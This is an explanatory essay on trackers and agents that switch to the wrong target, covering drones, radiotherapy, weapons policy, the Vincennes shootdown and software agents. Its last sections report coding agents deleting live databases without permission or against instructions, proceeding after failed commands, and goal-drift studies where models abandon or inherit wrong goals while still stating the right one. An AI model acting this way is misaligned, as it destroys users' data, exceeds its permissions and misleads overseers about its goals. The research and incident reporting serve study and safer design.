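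*Investigating the trackability of landmarks in NBI and WLI* (2026) applies the idea to whole videos from an endoscope, a camera used inside the body. The researchers ran each tracker to the end of a video and back, then averaged the distance between its forward and backward positions in each frame. Nobody had to mark the true positions, but the result only shows how closely the two passes match.

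If the tracker switches to the other cyclist under the trees, running it backwards from the end of the flight can reveal the mistake. The tracker follows the other cyclist back to the trees, and if it stays on that cyclist, it reaches the first frame on the wrong person. But the riders are also hard to tell apart in reverse, so the tracker may switch back to the sister under the trees and end on the right person, leaving the original switch unnoticed. The backward run can also suggest a switch that never happened, if the tracker stayed on the sister during the flight and fails only in reverse.

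A ten-minute flight has 18,000 frames, so a drone can't keep rechecking the whole flight. SENTRY's backward check covers only ten frames, so it can miss an older switch. Alansari and colleagues found that a longer window didn't help, as the score on the LaSOT benchmark was 70.2 with ten frames and 69.2 with thirty.

### Impossible movements and the other riders

A program can catch some switches by checking whether the target appears to move faster than a person could. If the sister is 1.8 metres tall and 100 pixels high in the picture, a jump of 200 pixels in one frame is 3.6 metres in a thirtieth of a second, or 108 metres per second. The program can safely flag that after allowing for the camera's own movement. But when the riders pass 10 pixels apart, a jump from one to the other is only 5.4 metres per second, an ordinary speed for a cyclist. The check therefore catches a leap to a distant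 rider but misses most swaps at a crossing.

Stricter motion rules also cause problems. A rule that assumes steady movement will wrongly flag the sister when she brakes or turns. SAMURAI, a version of SAM 2 with such a rule, gained the most from SENTRY on TNL2K, a dataset where targets often change direction. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to failures in SAMURAI's motion predictions.

A program can also track the distractors, so that it has to account for everyone in view. Suppose two masks, A and B, remain after a crossing, and the program compares each one's path with the earlier paths of the two riders:

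| Mask | Overlap with the sister's path | Overlap with the other cyclist's path |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A program that looks only for the sister would choose B. A program that has to give each rider a different mask can choose A for the sister and B for the other cyclist, for a total of 1.60, or the reverse, for 1.35. The first total is higher, so the program stays with A. SENTRY uses this kind of matching to filter its candidates. Following the distractors lowers SENTRY's speed from 38.7 to 32.8 frames a second.

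Tracking both riders also reveals when two boxes end up on one rider, leaving the other untracked. It doesn't reveal when the two riders' labels are swapped, because each rider still has exactly one box.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of switches. If their errors are independent, only 1% of switches get past both. But if the target model already describes the other cyclist in 8% of switches, and both checks miss those switches as a result, then slightly more than 8% get past both. A third check that uses the same target model would hardly help.

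In *PARMA*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five existing trackers on footage of similar-looking robots. All five were built on SAM 2.1 but had different rules for memory or for choosing masks. From about frame 2,700, all five followed the wrong robot, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

PARMA runs five versions of the tracker side by side with different memory rules, and a sixth that uses only the frame the person marked. When the boxes from the first five versions disagree, a small learned program chooses between them using 95 cues, some from the sixth version. The choice never changes what the versions store, so a wrong choice can't spread through their memories. PARMA was back on the right robot by frame 2,800. Different memories can therefore make the versions somewhat independent even when they share the same underlying model.

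But if all five boxes agree, PARMA accepts the result without further checks. It treats boxes as agreeing if their overlap is at least 0.5, so boxes on two riders who are passing each other can count as the same answer. On LaSOT's training videos, always choosing the best of the five would have added only 3.95 points out of 100 to DAM4SAM's score. That suggests the versions share many of their mistakes, although some of the points still missing must be due to imprecise boxes.

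A different kind of tracker should be more independent. *Models as Tools* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) pairs SAM 3 with a tracker that compares new frames with a picture of the target. SAM 3 may expand its selection from one train carriage to the whole train. The other tracker stays on the carriage but is more likely to switch to a nearby lookalike. If their results conflict for several frames, a vision-language model chooses between them. The two trackers aren't fully independent, because SAM 3's box determines where the other one searches. If SAM 3 follows the wrong cyclist down a side road, the sister may be outside the search area.

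A detector that examines each video frame separately keeps no memory of earlier frames, so an earlier mistake about the target can't carry over. *Detector-in-the-Loop Tracking* (2026) uses such a detector to correct SAM 2 in videos of a patient's airway, where the target is the opening between the vocal cords. This works well partly because a patient has only one such opening. If an operator had pointed at one of two cyclists, a cyclist detector would find both but wouldn't identify which one the operator chose.

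Vision-language models can compare the current rider with the operator's frame, but they make many mistakes. On 502 frames in which the target was in view, the checker in *When Trackers Fail* detected 60% of the tracking failures, and about 77% of its failure reports were correct. The program also skips this check whenever SAM 3 is confident enough, so it would miss a switch that SAM 3 makes with high confidence.

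Bundele and colleagues tested more directly whether VIGIL's inspecting model could tell lookalikes apart. They showed it the same frames twice, changing which of two objects was the target. In the hardest tests, where only appearance could reveal the right object, the model chose correctly both times in 58.4% of cases, up from 46.8% without special training on lookalikes. Random guessing would give 25%.

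A check that doesn't use pictures would avoid the problem of similar jackets. If the sister carries a radio tag, the drone can compare the tag's position with that of the rider in the box. A gap of 30 metres means something is wrong, though the tag may just be in the jacket she left at the café.

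## When the person should look again

Each of these checks misses some switches, so a designer also has to decide when the operator should look for herself. She could watch the whole flight, look every few minutes, or look only when an alarm sounds. The drone could wait for her approval before doing anything it can't undo, such as dropping the repair kit. It could also stop and hover after a set time unless she has confirmed the target again.

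Constant watching leaves the operator little time for anything else, which defeats much of the purpose of handing over control. Looking only after an alarm takes the least time, but an alarm that relies on the tracker's confidence can fail to sound while the drone follows the wrong rider. Having the drone stop unless the operator regularly taps "yes" avoids that weakness, but an operator who has to tap every two minutes will probably start doing it without looking.

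### Timing the check

Suppose the drone has a 2% chance of switching to the wrong rider in each minute and never switches back on its own. Suppose too that the operator notices any switch when she looks, and puts the drone back on her sister. The chance that the drone is on the wrong rider $t$ minutes after the last check is then

$$P(t) = 1 - 0.98^t$$

This gives 2% after one minute and 18% after ten. It makes no difference how long the drone flew before the last check. Here is what the formula gives for a ten-minute flight that ends with the drone dropping the repair kit:

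| Checks during the flight | Chance that the wrong rider gets the kit | Average time spent on the wrong rider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 57 seconds |
| One, at 5 minutes | 9.6% | 29 seconds |
| Four, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes | 4.0% | 12 seconds |
| One, at 9 minutes | 2.0% | 47 seconds |
| One, 10 seconds before the drop | 0.3% | 55 seconds |

A single check at nine minutes protects the delivery better than four checks at regular intervals. If the operator is filming, the regular checks are much better, because the single check leaves an early switch uncorrected for most of the flight.

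Real checks are less reliable than this. Suppose she misses one switch in five. The check at nine minutes then leaves a 5.3% chance of a wrong delivery. Four regular checks leave 4.9% if every look gives her a fresh chance to notice, but 7.0% if one switch in five is to a rider she can't tell from her sister however often she looks. The second case seems more realistic for two riders in similar jackets, so she would probably gain more from one look at a better picture than from several looks at the same kind of picture.

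Switches also tend to happen at particular moments. If the riders pass each other at three minutes and again at nine and a half, and each pass carries a 9.6% risk, the total risk over the flight is still 18%. But a check at nine minutes leaves a 9.6% risk instead of 2%. The best time to look is after the last crossing or absence and before the action. A program can often find that moment by detecting when two boxes overlap or when the target disappears.

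The worse a mistake would be, the more recent the last check needs to be. In the earlier examples, the film-maker's drone needed to be 83% likely to have the right rider, and the hospital robot 99.9% likely to have the right patient. If the chance of the target shifting is 2% a minute, the probability stays above 83% for about nine minutes after a check, but above 99.9% for only three seconds. The robot would therefore have to check at the bedside, immediately before handing over the medicine.

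Late checks are hardest to arrange when the link is poor. Suppose the drone can't reach the operator at nine minutes in one flight out of ten. If it drops the kit anyway, the chance of a wrong delivery rises from 2% to 3.6%, because those flights carry the full 18% risk. A backup check at eight minutes would lower this to 2.2%. If the drone instead keeps the kit whenever it can't reach her, the risk stays at 2% for the kits it does deliver, but a tenth of the riders get no kit. That rule may be fine on a summer afternoon but bad if the sister is stranded in the snow.

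If the operator takes five seconds to compare two pictures, a cyclist at 8 metres per second travels 40 metres before she answers, so she is approving a picture that is five seconds old. At 2% a minute, the added risk that the drone switches riders in that time is under 0.2%. But if the riders cross during those five seconds, the drone may now be following someone she didn't approve, so the program should cancel the approval and prompt her again.

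### What people miss while watching

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. At a 2% chance per minute, a switch happens about once every 50 minutes, so a drone operator would have even fewer events to keep her alert than Mackworth's volunteers had.

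People also watch a machine less carefully when it usually works, which researchers call *automation complacency*. In experiments that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993, volunteers did two tasks by hand while a computer monitored simulated engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they did well when watching the computer was their only task. An operator watching a drone that has worked all month, while also framing a shot and looking out for power lines, is in much the same position as the volunteers who did badly.

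Pylyshyn (2004), in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, found that even viewers who successfully tracked a set of moving targets were poor at recalling which was which. In the usual form of the task, eight identical circles appear on a screen, and some of them flash to show that they are the targets. All eight then move unpredictably for five to ten seconds, and the viewer picks out the targets at the end. People can follow about four this way, often with better than 90% accuracy. Pylyshyn also gave each target an identity, such as a number or a starting position. Viewers tended to lose these identities when objects came close together, and they mixed up two targets more often than a target and a non-target.

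An operator who watches both riders go under the trees may therefore mix up which one is her sister, even if she is right that they are the same two people. She might do better to follow only her sister. Cyclists also look different from one another, unlike identical circles, and in later experiments people did better when the objects kept visible identifying features, although they still didn't remember the identity of everything they followed. So even if she watched the whole crossing, she should check the rider's face, shoes or bicycle afterwards.

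### What to put on the screen

A box on the live picture lets the operator confirm only that the drone is following a cyclist in a dark jacket, and both riders fit that description. To judge whether it is following her sister, she needs to see the frame in which she marked her sister, with the outline she approved, next to a current view of the rider at the same size. The program should use a sharp recent frame for the current view, even if it is a second or two old.

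It would also help to show her both riders, without the tracking box, and ask her to pick out her sister. She would then have to compare them, whereas she might tap a "confirm" button by reflex. If she picks the rider the drone isn't following, either she or the tracker is wrong, and the drone can hover until she finds out which. A slow replay of the last crossing could help.

The old picture can mislead the operator if her sister has taken off her jacket, but the operator can use information the tracker lacks. She may remember that it was a warm day, or she can phone her sister.

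A designer can measure how well this works by occasionally showing the operator a picture of the wrong rider and recording whether she rejects it. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The results would replace the guess that she misses one switch in five, and the planted pictures might make her less complacent.

### Following a tumour during radiotherapy

Radiotherapy has a well-developed version of stopping by default. Tumours in the lung, liver or pancreas move as the patient breathes, so they are hard to hit without harming the tissue around them. An MRI-linac combines an MRI scanner with the machine that produces the radiation beam. A clinician outlines the tumour in one image, and software finds it in each new image, sometimes eight or more times a second.

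Current machines use this for *beam gating*. The beam runs while the target is inside a set region and stops when it leaves. Suppose a round tumour is 30 mm across, the region extends 3 mm beyond it on every side, and the beam stops whenever more than 5% of the tumour's area is outside. If a breath shifts the tumour by 4 mm, about 2% of it is outside and the beam stays on. At 6 mm, more than 9% is outside, so the machine pauses the beam until the tumour moves back.

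The gate limits the effect of a tracking mistake because the region stays in place whatever the software is following. If the software switches to a blood vessel outside the region, the beam stops, but if the vessel is inside, the beam can stay on after the tumour has moved out. A drone operator could similarly draw a corridor along the lane and have the drone hover if its target leaves the corridor. That would catch a switch to a rider who turns off at a junction, but not to one who stays beside the sister.

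With better tracking, the beam could follow the tumour instead of waiting for it, but a tracking mistake would then move the beam. *MRIgRT real-time target tracking* (Blöcker, Görts and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrackRAD2025, a contest to find programs accurate enough for such methods. Each program received an outline of the target in the first frame of an MRI video and had to outline it in every later frame. The organizers received 24 successful final submissions from 14 teams and tested them on data from 50 patients. Four of the top five teams built on SAM 2.

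The main accuracy score, the *Dice coefficient*, is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. The organizers also measured the distance between the centers of the outlines. Five people independently drew outlines for 20 test patients, which gave a measure of how much human observers disagree.

| Comparison | Dice coefficient | Distance between centers |
|---|---|---|
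| Winning program against the correct outline | 0.891 | 1.7 mm |
| Fifth-placed program against the correct outline | 0.880 | 2.2 mm |
| One observer against the observers' consensus | 0.891 | 2.7 mm |
| One observer against another | 0.853 | 4.0 mm |
| First outline repeated in every frame | 0.773 | 3.6 mm |

The best programs were about as close to the correct outline as an individual observer was to the consensus. This is a good result, but it is a fairly easy standard to meet for the position of the center, because copying the first outline into every frame, without tracking, gave a smaller error than the typical distance between two observers. Observers disagree mostly because the edge of a tumour is hard to see, so their disagreement is a poor guide to how often a program loses the tumour or follows something else.

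The top five programs all did clearly worse than usual on two patients. One patient's tumour had a blurry edge. The other's moved at right angles to the image, so it was partly or completely missing from several frames. A program that always draws an outline would have to draw it round something else in those frames.

The scoring encouraged programs to outline something rather than leave a frame blank. When a program gave no outline for a frame with a marked target, its Dice score for the frame was 0 and its distance error was the full length of the image. If the image is 300 mm long, that error is 300 mm. A program that outlines a blood vessel 20 mm from the tumour also gets a Dice score of 0, but its distance error is only 20 mm. The organizers advised teams to repeat their last outline in frames they would otherwise leave blank. When Blöcker and colleagues rescored the contest with the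 blanks filled in this way, one team rose from tenth place to third and another from thirteenth to eighth.

Those blanks were mistakes, since the target was there. In a clinic, though, a blank could just pause the beam for an eighth of a second, while an outline in the wrong place could keep the beam on. A hospital choosing a program for gating should therefore count wrong outlines and missing outlines separately.

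### Weapons that lose contact with the operator

Some weapons continue toward the target an operator selected even after losing their radio link. Nobody can then look at the target again, so policy has to define beforehand what the operator's choice covers.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets US policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz,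 2025) set out to correct the common misconception that the directive requires a "human in the loop".

A semi-autonomous weapon is defined by what it is intended to do, so one that switches targets by mistake presumably stays semi-autonomous. The switch would count as an *unintended engagement*, which includes force against people or objects that the operators didn't intend to target. For a single target, the policy seems clear that the operator's choice doesn't cover whatever the weapon strikes instead.

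The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get new input from the operator. The time limit restricts how old the operator's decision can get, much as a maximum interval between checks does for the drone. But a weapon can stop in response to a switch only if it detects the switch, so the rule works much better when the weapon loses its target than when it switches to another target without detecting it.

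The 2012 version dealt with lost links more directly, requiring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version doesn't repeat that sentence, but its general rule on stopping still applies, and it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure.

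Under the directive, a target group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a commander approves an attack on one formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation has broken up by the time the weapons arrive. If the weapons now look for separate tanks that supposedly belonged to it, the article argues, this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment. It is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the attack were unlawful. The commander approved an attack on particular tanks, but the weapons' goal has changed to anything nearby that fits a description.

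In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so that the user doesn't choose the specific target. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of targets and on the duration and area of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. A weapon that stays on the target its operator chose falls outside the ICRC's definition, but one that silently switches targets arguably comes close to fitting it, because no person chose what it will strike.

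The law of war also covers mistakes discovered during an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective. If the operator has no link to the weapon, a switch to a different target can't become apparent to them. What the commander could have foreseen before launch then matters more, including how likely the weapon was to confuse its target with something nearby.

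None of this was settled in 2026. A presidential memorandum of June 5 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the document as the center of Washington's argument about military AI. Countries still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security cites disagreement over definitions as one reason UN efforts to agree on a binding ban by 2026 fell short.

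Governments also lack neutral evidence about what these weapons can do. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a maker's success rate is only a claim, and it may count lost targets and wrong targets together. Sources even disagree about how autonomous current drones are. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone, as autonomous, while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says nobody has yet fielded a drone that is fully autonomous from start to finish.

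CSIS also wants the directive to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons. The directive would then have to address target switches that happen before launch, when the software confuses two entries in a list and sends a weapon after an object that no person chose.

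## Screens, files and identifiers as pointers in software agents

An identifier can come to refer to a different object while people are still relying on it. This happened aboard the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988, when the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers gave each aircraft on the radar a track number, which the crew used to look up its height and speed. The airliner's number changed during its seven-minute flight, and the old number then went to another aircraft.

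### The track number on the *Vincennes*

The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that the ship first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. About five minutes into the flight, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner was then a little over 20 miles away, at about 9,000 feet and 360 knots.

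Crew members told the captain that the approaching aircraft was descending, as an attacking fighter might, but it climbed the whole way. Cox (2018), in *H-020-1*, a history by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes the error to an identifying number. In this account, the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The number referred to a US Navy jet that was descending at that speed on its way back to its carrier.

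The official investigation suggests instead that a crew member under stress misread his display, or read out distances that others took for heights. It also concludes that no track crossover occurred, because 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once. But this doesn't rule out someone using 4474 after it had been reassigned. Two crew members recalled a speed of 445 to 450 knots, much closer to the distant aircraft's speed than to the airliner's. But they also recalled a height of about 7,800 feet, which fits neither aircraft before the missiles hit. *The Vicennes incident*, written more than five years later, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

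Even if the number caused the false reports, those reports may not have caused the shooting. One senior officer who reviewed the investigation thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, while another thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

The investigators attributed part of the mistake to a different pointer. As the airliner took off, an operator selected it to read its identification signal. His selection moved with the airliner, but the equipment kept reading signals from the airport, which military aircraft also used. It picked up a military signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter.

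### How an agent keeps hold of "this one"

A *software agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions on a computer, such as clicking a button or deleting a file. Suppose an office worker points to an unpaid invoice from a printing firm and tells an agent to cancel it. The agent can keep track of which invoice the worker meant in several ways.

| Pointer | How it can come to stand for something else | What usually happens then |
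|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | The page moves, or a pop-up covers the spot | The click lands on whatever is there |
| Position in a list | The list re-sorts or a new row appears | The agent acts on another row |
| Reference to one page element | The page replaces that element | A "stale element" error stops the action |
| Element label, such as "Cancel" | Another button now has the label | The agent presses the other button |
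| File path | Someone moves the file and saves another under its name | The agent opens the new file |
| Database or cloud identifier | The system reuses it for a new object | The agent changes the new object |
| Phrase in the agent's text | A summary drops the detail that told two things apart | The agent picks whatever still fits |

A stale-element error is the safest result in the table because the agent has to look again. Programmers often avoid the error by having the program search for the label each time. This makes the agent more reliable on pages that redraw often, but it also lets the pointer attach to a new object without raising an error.

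A path or identifier can end up pointing to nothing or to the wrong target. If someone deletes an invoice file, an agent that tries to open it gets a "file not found" error. If someone then saves a different invoice under the same name, the agent opens the wrong file without an error. SQLite, a widely used database program, can give a new row the number of a deleted one. Linux reuses the numbers of programs that have finished, so an agent that stops program 4312 an hour after looking it up may stop a different program.

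Some pointers are designed to change targets. In Git, a system for storing versions of code, a branch name such as "main" stands for whichever version is newest. A commit hash, a long code that Git calculates from the contents and history of one version, always stands for that version. An agent that tests "main" in the morning and releases "main" in the afternoon may release code it never tested.

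Phrases are the hardest pointers to check because they don't produce errors. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, its *context*, so long-running agents often replace older text with a summary. The worker might write "cancel the March invoice from the printers, the one without a purchase order", which the summary shortens to "cancel the printers' March invoice". If there are two March invoices from the printers, the agent may choose the wrong one. The system has replaced part of what the person supplied with its own output, as a tracker does when it learns from its own box.

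### When an agent deletes the wrong thing

Pointers failed in these ways in several incidents from 2025 and 2026. These incidents differ from disobedience, in which an agent acts on the object it intended but without permission. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if it had reached the object the agent described in its plan.

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before. Moving the files into a real folder would have been fine, so the error was in what the folder's name referred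 to.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, described a more complicated case in early 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that manages cloud resources and lists them in a *state file*. The file was missing from his new computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. He wanted to remove only the duplicates. During the clean-up, the agent swapped in an older state file that listed the live website, so "the resources in the state file" now meant the website instead of the duplicates. The agent then ran a command that destroys everything listed in the file, which deleted the live database. His cloud provider later restored it.

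An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, involved both problems. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working in a test environment in April 2026 when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which deleted the company's live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked the volume's identifier. The agent had the wrong referent, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

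The best-known incident of this period occurred in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The problem was mainly disobedience. A better pointer wouldn't have helped, because Lemkin didn't want the agent to delete any database.

These accounts come mostly from the people who lost data, and they don't show how often such mistakes happen. An agent's own explanation is also weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and can give a plausible but wrong cause. The commands and the missing data are better evidence, and in Grigorev's case they are enough to show which list the agent used.

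### The gap between looking and acting

Many wrong referents arise because an agent looks at something, spends time choosing an action, and then acts on a computer that has changed in the meantime. Programmers call this a *time of check to time of use* problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that use web pages:

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

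Here $s_c$ is the state of the page when the agent looks, $s_u$ is the state when it acts, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is what action $a$ applies to in state $s$. In the office worker's case, $a$ might be a click on the third row. If a new invoice appears at the top of the list between the look and the click, the third row holds a different invoice, and the agent cancels that one.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten ordinary desktop tasks. The gap between taking a screenshot and clicking averaged 6.51 seconds, a long time for a computer, and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. This is a small sample from one computer, and a faster model would shorten the gap, but any agent that has to think about a screenshot before clicking will have one.

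Suppose a new invoice appears at the top of the list every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the agent cancels 100 invoices by clicking on rows. With a gap of 6.51 seconds each time, the list is exposed for 651 seconds in all. The chance that at least one click lands on the wrong invoice is

$$1 - e^{-651/600} \approx 0.66$$

If the agent instead confirmed the row a tenth of a second before each click, the chance would be about 1.7%.

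Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and on nine web pages they had built to change at set moments. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates failed when the layout moved, while those that used references to page elements often still worked. If the intended element had disappeared, agents using references usually got an error instead of acting on something else. One agent, Midscene, read the page's structure but still clicked by coordinates, and it was as fragile as the agents that worked from screenshots. This kind of failure therefore depends on the pointer the agent uses when it acts, even if it had a better one when it read the page.

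A stable pointer doesn't help when the object it points to changes. In one of the tests, the agent is allowed to buy a ticket only if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding. The purchase breaks the user's condition, but it isn't a referent switch because the agent still buys the right ticket.

The same gap exists for agents that call other programs without looking at a screen. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and book it after somebody else has taken it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that need at least two such calls, and judged that 56 depended on something staying the same between a check and a later action. A mistake is possible in those 56 tasks, but most of the time nothing would change during the gap.

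Their most effective remedy was to combine the check and the action into one call, with no model reasoning in between. In their messaging tests, this cut the average gap between the two from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. It suits checks that ordinary code can do, such as whether an hour is free, but not ones that need the model's judgment. Their other remedies did little. Rewriting the user's instructions reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. With all the remedies together, the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

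Jiang and colleagues left the agent's planning unchanged and added a check just before each action. Their program records changes to the page while the model is thinking. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. But a harmless change can also stop the agent, so a ticking clock on the page might block every click. Xu's version compares the screen just before the click with the earlier screenshot, which takes under a tenth of a second. It can't detect a change that leaves the screen looking the same, such as a button that now does something else.

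Most of this work comes from security researchers, because an attacker can change a page on purpose to make an agent make a mistake. There isn't much of it yet. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on the problem.

### Agents that drift from their goal

An agent can also keep the right objects in view and start pursuing a different goal. Researchers call this *goal drift*. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested it in 2025 with a simulated stock-trading job, which Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reused with newer models. The agent's instructions set one goal, such as making as much profit as possible, while messages from simulated colleagues and news reports push it towards another, such as cutting emissions. The two goals require different stocks. Menon and colleagues calculate drift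 from the money in each kind:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the amount in stocks that serve the other goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with $80 of its $100 in stocks that serve the assigned goal has a drift of 0.2. Drift is 0 for perfect adherence and 1 for a complete change of goal.

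Arike and colleagues found drift in several models and thought the main cause was pattern-matching, in which a model continues the behavior already in its context. Menon and colleagues found much less drift in newer models. Over 30 steps of pressure towards another goal, drift stayed close to zero in every model they tested except GPT-4o-mini, which is older and weaker.

The other models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with the record of its decisions in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had just resisted the pressure, now adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason before answering did better, but those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it well. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

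An agent that can correctly state its goal may therefore still be acting on a different one. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Such an agent would give a reassuring answer if asked about its goal, so it is better to check its holdings.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the agent's main instructions after 15 steps and left the record of its earlier steps in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept working toward the old goal. When a user corrects the target partway through a job, restarting the agent with a clean context may be safer than adding the correction to a long record of work on the wrong target.

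The takeover test used the record of a single drifted run, with ten repetitions per model, and results often varied widely between repetitions. In a second setting, a simulated emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the environment. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The experiments still show that resisting pressure and resisting a bad record are separate abilities that need separate tests.

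*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal drift" for a different problem, in which a smaller task crowds out the main one. For example, an agent that has to identify an actress finds her in its first search, then runs three more searches about the same film. A second model trained to watch for this and step in raised scores on seven sets of questions by 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 without the training. But a model trained to detect wasted effort might not detect an agent working efficiently on the wrong invoice.

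### Losing the object or losing the goal

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In *binding drift*, the goal and the object are still in the agent's text, but the agent loses the link between them. For example, an agent told to cancel the printers' invoice might still have that instruction and a list of invoices, but cancel the caterers' invoice instead. In *commitment drift*, the goal itself drops out of the later text, and the agent does something else. Binding drift can produce a referent switch, and commitment drift corresponds to goal abandonment.

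Arjmandi tested the distinction on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games whose rules the player has to work out. A language model proposes goals and moves, but ordinary code decides what to accept and keeps the records. Two parts can be switched off separately. The *binding repair* shows the model each goal next to the objects it concerns. The *commitment store* holds a plan that the model consults when choosing its next move.

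The software also works out, in the background, the plan that the full system would have made. It then scores the agent's moves against this plan. A move counts as a binding error if the agent takes the planned action but hits the wrong object. It counts as abandonment if the agent neither takes the planned action nor hits the planned object. There were three runs of each version on the main game:

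| Version | Binding error | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
| Without the binding repair | 0 | 0 |
| Without the commitment store | 0 | 1 |
| Without either | Undefined | Undefined |

Abandonment rose from 0 to 1 when Arjmandi removed the commitment store, meaning the agent departed from the plan at every scored step. This is partly due to how abandonment is measured. Without the store, the agent never sees the plan it is scored against, so it is unlikely to follow that plan closely. The result shows that the store makes the agent follow its plan, but not that an agent without one forgets what its user wanted.

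Binding error stayed at 0 even without the binding repair, because code controlled the link between a move and its object. When the agent clicked, the software used the coordinates to identify the object clicked, and it kept wrong hits from affecting the records. Arjmandi therefore couldn't show that removing the repair causes binding drift, only that removing it made no difference in a system where code already controlled that link. This is encouraging for designers, since a database identifier handled by code is much less likely to change than a phrase a model must reinterpret at every step.

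Code can also link a click to the wrong object. An early version of the code assigned each click to the first object on its list that contained the spot, when it should have chosen the smallest. It made 96 such mistakes in one run, which were counted as drift that hadn't happened. This is the same problem as the jacket and the rider, even though the program had the exact coordinates.

The evidence is thin. One researcher did the work, the main comparison comes from a single game, and the abandonment score exists for only two of the three runs without the store. The agent completed no level in any of 52 runs, so the study doesn't show whether either mechanism helps an agent finish a task. Distinguishing the two problems is still useful because they need different fixes. Repeating "cancel the printers' invoice" at every step helps an agent that has lost its goal, but not one that has attached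 the phrase to the wrong invoice.

### A procedure for acting on the right object

For the office worker's invoice, a designer could combine the lessons above in four steps:

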